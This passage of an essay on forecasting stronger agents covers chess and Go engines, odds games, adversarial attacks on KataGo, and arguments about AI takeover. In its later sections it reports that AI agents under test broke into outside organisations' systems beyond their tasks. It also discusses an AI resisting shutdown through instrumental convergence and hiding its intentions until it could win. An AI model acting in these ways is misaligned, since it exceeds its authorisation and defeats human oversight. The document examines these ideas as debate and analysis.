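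### Beating the players in the data

Sometimes a predictor plays better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on chess games from Lichess, excluding all players above a certain rating. The models read the games as text, one character at a time, without seeing the board or being given the rules. To turn a model into a player, the researchers set a temperature, which controls how strongly the player favors the moves the model gives the highest probability. A temperature of 1 gives the sampled player, and a temperature near 0 gives the greedy one.

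At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 0.95 per game against one rated 1000. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain comes from averaging. Suppose that in some position weak players find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally often among ten bad moves. A perfect predictor of these players gives the right move a probability of 40% and each bad move 6%. The sampled player then blunders as often as they do, but the greedy player always makes the right move, because the blunders are split among ten moves and the right move is the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, so their models come close to testing Regan's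 idea of a thousand weak players voting on each move.

The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, a model needs a low temperature to beat the best player in the group it learned from, because a perfect predictor of the group, sampled at a temperature of 1, performs exactly as well as the group's average. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of positions in which the weakest model chose Stockfish's best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but most of that came from large gains in a few positions. This is consistent with a weak player who plays reasonably until one blunder at a critical moment.

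Averaging can't help when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them take a pawn that turns out to be a trap, the greedy player takes it every time and does worse than the sampled player. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model failed to improve. They think a player rated 1000 plays something like a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy player rated 2000. They also found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, although they could measure this only in positions that occurred often. A limit in the network itself would explain the results equally well, since none of the three models got much beyond 1500 and all of them had to play without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help decide between these explanations.

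The experiment is only limited evidence about predicting a stronger agent. The models removed errors that the players made inconsistently, but they didn't find moves that few of the players would have considered. Zhang and colleagues state that they have no evidence of novel solutions beyond human experts. When a weak model predicts a strong agent, it spreads its probabilities over several moves because it doesn't know which one the agent will choose, rather than because the agent makes errors. Choosing the model's most probable move still helps, as it did in the ten-decision game, but only where that move is already right. It doesn't help the imitator at the four doors, which gives every door the same probability.

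### Asking for a win

A different way to get stronger play out of a predictor is to tell it something about the game it is to predict, for instance that White won. Tom Shlomi raised this possibility in his exchange with titotal. For a single move, the effect follows from Bayes' rule:

new probability of the move = old probability × (chance of winning after the move) / (overall chance of winning).

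Suppose players in a certain position make a safe move 90% of the time and win half of those games. The other 10% of the time they sacrifice a rook and win 80% of those games, so they win 53% overall. Conditioning the model on a win raises the probability of the sacrifice from 10% to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.53, or about 15%. A player that samples its move from the conditioned model wins about 54.5% of the time, up from 53%, and a player that always picks the model's most likely move still makes the safe one. A player that compared the two winning chances directly would sacrifice every time.

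The model must also learn how winning depends on the move, which requires records of both wins and losses. If the agent wins every game, the records contain no losses, so conditioning on a win adds nothing. This may be why the approach worked for the Decision Transformer, whose random training data had a wide range of results. In the ten-decision game, perfect conditioning on a win would pick out the one winning line, but finding that line takes the calculation that the weak predictor couldn't do.

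The winning chances in the records also depend on who was playing. If weak opponents often fall for a simple trap, a model asked to produce a win will set that trap more often, and a strong opponent will punish it. A sacrifice that wins 80% of the time for players who know how to follow it up may lose for a model that doesn't.

If a model takes players' ratings as inputs, as Maia-2 does, you can also ask it for a strong player's moves instead of asking for a win. The open-source Go program KataGo has a similar network, which KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes as trained to predict human moves across all ranks and time periods. Users can set it to predict how professionals of a particular year would have played. Its developers suggest using it in teaching, to point out mistakes that a slightly stronger player would have avoided. Requesting a high rank specifies whose play to imitate, but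 the network still has to be capable of playing that well. If nobody in the data has reached the requested rank, the model has no examples of play at that level and has to extrapolate.

Game developers who want reliable control over strength tend to add a search. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) trained a model to estimate players' strength from their games, then used it to steer a tree search so that the program plays in a human style at a chosen level.

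### Learning the working as well as the answer

Strong language models can write out their reasoning, which chess records don't include. A weaker model can then learn to predict both the answer and the steps that led to it. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

Early attempts trained mostly on finished replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined training a smaller model on the responses of a company's model, such as ChatGPT. The imitators had no access to the original's training data or to the probabilities behind its words, so each response gave them a single sample from those probabilities. According to the summary in *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024), a survey of language models' weaknesses, this training improved the smaller models, but they still fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. In these areas a few tokens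 determine the result, as in the invented 200-token solution.

Later developers had more success at getting small models to imitate a larger model's reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on the written reasoning of its larger model R1, and they did far better at competition mathematics than earlier models of their size.

An invented example shows why the reasoning could help so much. Suppose that a small model, asked for the answer alone, gives the right one a probability of 10%, which is a loss of 2.3 nats. The large model's solution breaks the problem into 50 steps, and the small model can predict each step with a probability of 99.5%. Its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.995^50, or 78%, so the total loss is 0.25 nats even though the text is longer. In Rohatgi and colleagues' terms, the small model may be able to represent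 each step of the reasoning even though it could never represent the rule that goes straight from question to answer.

The chance of a correct result falls as the solution gets longer. At the same accuracy per step, it is 8% for a 500-step solution, which is worse than guessing the answer directly. Either the steps must become more reliable, or the model must be able to recover from errors. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance over 500 steps rises to 78% again. It can learn to do this only from reasoning that includes mistakes and their corrections. Textbook proofs leave these out, as do recordings of a good driver. A model's rough working often includes them, so learning from it is similar to asking an expert what to do after a mistake.

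The written steps also have to be short enough to learn from. Cao and Vempala's example of 49990139543 is small enough to factor by trying one prime after another, but that could take about 20,000 divisions, and for a product hundreds of digits long, no known method would finish. Writing out a chess program's search through a hundred million positions a second would also produce far more text for a single move than any model could use. Somebody would have to find a shorter argument for the move, and some of the best moves may not have one.

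## When the result cannot be foretold either

You can be almost certain that Kasparov will beat a club player because chess leaves Kasparov room to play much better, both sides start with the same pieces, the club player knows no trick that works against him, and Kasparov wants to win. If any of these stops being true, the forecast can fail, even though Kasparov is still the stronger player.

### Little room to play better

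In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the program keeps to the game. A machine would have other options if it could turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

Parts of chess are like this too. Computers have worked out the result of every position with up to seven pieces, and a person can play some of these by following a few simple rules. For example, a defender with a rook against a rook and a pawn who reaches the Philidor position can use such rules to draw against any program. But other seven-piece positions are forced wins that take more than 500 moves, which no human could find. A program that looks up the answers will win those, and most of its moves will make no sense to you.

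Solving a game doesn't by itself remove the stronger player's advantage. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, but people still lose to good draughts programs because they don't know the perfect moves. The advantage disappears only when the weaker player already plays about as well as the game allows.

Strong players can come close to that limit without reaching it. In DeepMind's main match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It was clearly stronger, yet a forecast that it would win each game would have been wrong about five times in six. A forecast that it would not lose would have been right 99.4% of the time. How predictable the result is therefore depends on which outcomes the forecast includes.

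### Starting without a queen

Chess players of very different strength sometimes make a game fairer by giving odds, meaning the stronger side starts with pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tried this against Stockfish 14 at its strongest setting on Lichess. He estimates his rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, so the Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million with equal pieces.

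With Stockfish's queen removed, he lost only one game in ten. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, he started with 39 points against 30. He then exchanged pieces whenever he could. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, so the nine-point lead is proportionally larger, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Removing a rook instead helped him much less. He lost about twenty games before his first draw and needed about thirty more to win one. The extra rook usually sits in the corner during the opening, so in that phase he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

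titotal invited his readers to guess the results before reading on. One of them posted his guesses afterwards:

| Stockfish starts without | titotal's win rate | One reader's guess |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | about 90% | 1% |
| Two bishops | about 50% | 0.2% |
| A rook | about 2% | 0.1% |

The reader got the order right but was far off on the sizes. He explained that he had expected titotal to play his normal game rather than adopt a plan suited to the extra material. He also pointed out that Stockfish's network had never trained on positions like these, which cannot arise from the normal start.

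Another weakness may have mattered more. Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best reply, and when it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against the best reply. Suppose it can choose between two moves. After a solid move, you would go on to win 95% of the time. The other move sets a trap. If you see the trap you win easily, but you miss it 40% of the time and then lose. Setting the trap would save Stockfish 40 games in 100 and the solid move only 5, but Stockfish assumes that you will see the trap, so it plays the solid move. (These numbers are invented.)

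### Programs built to give odds

The Leela team has since built players for this situation. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that ordinary Leela networks played worse the more pieces they gave up, and that a network missing a bishop seemed to play as if the bishop were still on the board. The team then trained networks specifically for odds games. According to a commenter on Gillen's *Some Data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), who was unsure of the details, these networks were trained against the Maia networks, which predict human moves. If so, part of the stronger player's advantage comes from a model that predicts the weaker player's moves one by one.

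Two matches at knight odds suggest how much difference the special network made. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings, David Navara in March 2024 and Awonder Liang in December 2024. Navara easily beat an ordinary network set to expect a weaker opponent, while Liang lost to the special one.

The table adds results at other odds. The rook-odds results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The queen-odds results and those against Joel Benjamin come from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, where grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the bots, reported the scores. Leela's score counts a draw as half a win.

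| Leela starts without | Human's time for the game | Opponents | Won, drawn, lost by Leela | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Lichess players rated over 3000 at this speed | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
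| Knight (ordinary network) | Various fast speeds | Navara | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Knight (special network) | Various fast speeds | Liang | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Knight (special network) | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |

Leela generally moves fast whatever the time limit, so the limit mainly affects the human. At rook odds, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds in games of three minutes plus two seconds a move. Benjamin, rated about 2473, narrowly beat the same bot when he had an hour.

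Even with plenty of time and an extra rook, players found Leela hard to beat. In Jerusalem, nobody won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players who scored 90 to 92% lost. Leela kept the position complicated, gradually reduced its disadvantage and waited for one serious error.

The strongest human players can still beat an engine if they are given enough extra material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. International masters (one title below grandmaster) and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

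Gillen cautions that his data, from public games against a related bot, probably overstate Leela's strength, because he wins slightly more often than you would expect from them. A commenter who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess reported beating that bot after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. With only a queen and two rooks, Leela had few ways to complicate the game, and late in the game he could examine each one. Giving up pieces also leaves the stronger player with fewer options that it can search better than you can.

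### How well people guessed

Ratings did not help much in predicting these results, since they come from games with equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 rating points. It inferred that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush AlphaZero playing without its queen. If a queen is worth nine pawns, losing it would lower AlphaZero's rating by 1,800 points, to 1700. The Leela team puts each point of material at about 70 rating points, which would make a queen worth only 630. They said their queen-odds bot performed somewhere between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. These ratings come from different scales, so only the size of the disagreement between the estimates means much.

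People erred in both directions about queen odds. One of titotal's readers thought that an extra queen would hardly help an amateur, but the amateur won easily. Another commenter guessed that humans would reliably beat an engine at queen odds even if its training cost trillions of dollars. Kaufman's project used home computers to train an engine that, in three-minute games at those odds, breaks even with humans close to international-master strength. The commenter was right only about the best players, and only when they have time to think.

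Specialists did better and were less sure of themselves. Before Benjamin's match, Kaufman, posting as lkaufman (2024) in the same thread, called the result "hard to predict" at that speed, although he would have expected Leela to win a faster match. The score of 4.5 to 3.5 fits that doubt. Specialists were still sometimes surprised. In Jerusalem, Leela's results when playing without two knights corresponded to a rating of only 1743, far below what the team had expected based on faster games, perhaps because several of the opponents were underrated children.

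By the end of 2025, the bots had played more than a million odds games, and the Leela team could estimate that a slow match would be fair against an opponent rated about 2400 if the bot was missing a rook, or about 2600 if it was missing a knight. People could forecast results again once they had seen how such games usually go. Old results can mislead, though. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 at knight odds, according to a headline in the *'AI chess' directory* on gwern.net. A forecast based on that match would have been badly wrong about Caruana.

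### Strength with a hole in it

A strong player may have a weakness that its record doesn't reveal. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to attack KataGo, which normally plays Go far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Although it didn't play Go well, it had learned to lead KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges.

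The main method begins with a small group of the attacker's stones that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo seems to rate the ring as safe until the attacker is about to capture it, by which time it is too late.

Humans could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a version of KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. An observer would have given him almost no chance based on the ratings alone, but would have backed him after learning about the ring, though perhaps without being able to say where on the board he would build it.

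KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, a team that included Pelrine, Wang and Gleave tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a network of a different design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of their games against the defended programs, mostly with variations on the ring. Fixing a known weakness appears to be much easier than fixing the whole class of weaknesses it belongs to.

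KataGo's record against ordinary opponents is accurate, but they hardly ever build the ring, so the record contains almost no evidence about how KataGo handles it. KataGo was not efficient relative to anyone who knew the trick. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in odds chess. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess blog post, describes beating the knight-odds bot with a 250-year-old opening line. Xiong thought his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win his prize.

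The Go attacker could play a great many practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which an opponent in a single contest may not be able to do. An agent that notices its losses and learns from them is harder to exploit twice, but an outsider can't easily tell whether such an agent still has weaknesses.

### The wrong goal, or an unknown one

If a passenger thinks her friend is driving her to the airport, but he thinks she is catching a train, she will be confidently wrong about where they will end up. His skill makes her forecast worse, because he will drive straight to the station, whereas a poor driver might get lost and end up near the airport.

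The odds bots are a small example of this. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening has gone well for the human, it often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, and stronger ones play on. A spectator who assumed that Leela always plays for a win would predict too few draws, especially against weak opponents, whom it could probably have beaten.

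If you don't know the goal at all, you can forecast only what would help with most goals, which Arbital calls instrumental convergence. The friend will need fuel wherever he is going, and he will try not to crash. Similarly, an AI system with almost any ambitious aim would have reason to want money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off. You can therefore predict something about its next steps but very little about the outcome, whereas with a stronger agent you can usually predict the outcome better than the moves.

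The inference also depends on what the agent can do and how open-ended its goal is. Stockfish never tries to acquire a second computer, though one would help it win, because it can only choose chess moves. For an agent with a modest task and a deadline, gathering resources may take longer than doing the task.

A correct forecast of the result doesn't cover what happens on the way. A passenger can be sure of catching her flight without knowing whether the driver will speed or damage another car. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations that were not part of their assigned tasks. Forecasting that kind of harm requires knowing what the agent avoids as well as what it seeks, and a record of completed tasks contains little about what it avoids.

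### The argument that people would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the asymmetry to AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate easy predictions from hard ones. You can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, but not where each molecule will go. Likewise, they hold that it is easy to predict that a superhuman AI would win a conflict with humanity, though nobody can say how.

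The ice cube example supports less of this argument than it seems to. Like the tossed coins, the ice cube doesn't depend on anything choosing well, and it would still melt if its molecules were replaced with others that move at random. Their conclusion needs the kind of forecast people make about Deep Blue, in which the result depends on the agent choosing well. Their account of intelligence provides the basis for such a forecast. They describe intelligence as two abilities, predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and define a superintelligence as a system that exceeds humans at almost every task of both kinds.

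The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training and do not write their goals in by hand, so a powerful system will probably end up wanting things that nobody intended.
2. Few of the things it might want would be best served by keeping people alive and in control.
3. People would therefore be in its way, or would be using resources that it could use.
4. In a conflict with something better at predicting and steering, people lose, by means they would not foresee.

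Vingean uncertainty enters only at step 4. The first two steps concern the system's goal, and there Yudkowsky and Soares claim that most possible goals lead to the same end for us, without claiming to know which goal the system would have. Someone could accept the whole chess argument and still reject the book's conclusion by disputing step 1.

The surprise they expect goes beyond unfamiliar moves with familiar pieces. Yudkowsky had earlier given the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, even if they had not thought of it. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. A chess novice, by contrast, knows the rules of the game he is losing. If humanity were in the same position as the eleventh-century people,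 its failure to think of a winning plan for the AI would be no evidence that none exists.

### Whether chess is a guide

titotal directed his experiment at a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that he could beat Stockfish, which is better than any grandmaster, if he had an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have the world's armies on their side, while the AI would still depend on them for electricity. A less intelligent AI that people controlled might also help them to defeat it.

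He did not claim to know how large an advantage would be enough. He accepted that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side, and that having 30% more people would be far from enough.

The later odds bots weakened titotal's main piece of evidence. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong version of his post, speculated that Stockfish's style is poorly suited to hopeless positions, while a program that accounts for human mistakes does extremely well from the same start. titotal's general point still holds, since every program so far loses at some handicap. But an amateur's result against a program that isn't built to exploit him gives only a lower limit on what intelligence can overcome.

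Readers also criticized the assumption that people would discover the AI early. An AI that could hide its intentions would wait until it expected to win, so detecting it is part of the contest. Chess has no equivalent, because both players see the whole board and a player who is a queen down cannot delay the game until the odds improve. Gillen thinks playing Leela is a good exercise for people who believe structural advantages always outweigh intelligence. He doesn't think it settles whether people could keep AI systems contained while using them for research, since his own doubts about that plan have little to do with how capable a superintelligence would be.

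The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using chess as a model. In a 2025 essay that presents AI as a normal technology, they argued that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limits are so severe that a machine can pull far ahead. In tasks such as forecasting political events, they think chance limits everyone's accuracy and skilled people are already close to the limit. If they are right, much of the world is closer to noughts and crosses than the book assumes.

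The pinball professionals avoid the chaotic bounces instead of predicting them, which suggests a reply. An agent that steers well can likewise arrange things so that it doesn't need to predict what nobody can. It would also need room to outperform people in only a few areas, provided that those areas gave it power over the rest. Chess can't show whether such areas exist, or whether people with AI tools of their own could keep up in them.

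### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The physicist David Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover next year would already have discovered it. This argument has the same form as the copying argument, with discoveries in place of chess moves.

One of Deutsch's admirers used the idea in an online exchange about whether people can foresee what a superhuman AI would do to them. He argued that chess programs don't create new knowledge, so being able to predict that one will win doesn't support predictions about an AI that does create it. His opponent replied that he couldn't write the novelist Brandon Sanderson's next book, but could predict that it would sell well, get good reviews and be better than anything he could write himself.

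The admirer answered that we are familiar with writers, and that the less you know about how something works, the less you can usefully predict about it. He also held that human minds can in principle think any thought another mind can, so an AI would have no special advantage in making discoveries. His opponent thought this ignored speed, memory and a program's ability to modify itself, since being able to reach an idea eventually is little help against a rival who reaches it first.

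Deutsch's principle concerns which discoveries somebody will make, and a forecast of the result doesn't name any, so the principle does not refute step 4. The remark about familiarity is a stronger objection. Readers trust Sanderson because of his earlier books, and people trust Kasparov because of his games, but nobody has a record of conflicts between humanity and a superhuman AI. Odds chess shows how much sensible guesses can differ without such a record.

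Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their forecast doesn't need a track record, because a system that steers the world better than people do, in nearly every domain, will get its way against them almost by definition. The disagreement is then about whether a real system would fit that definition. KataGo seemed to fit it in Go until opponents found they could beat it by exploiting a ring-shaped group of stones.
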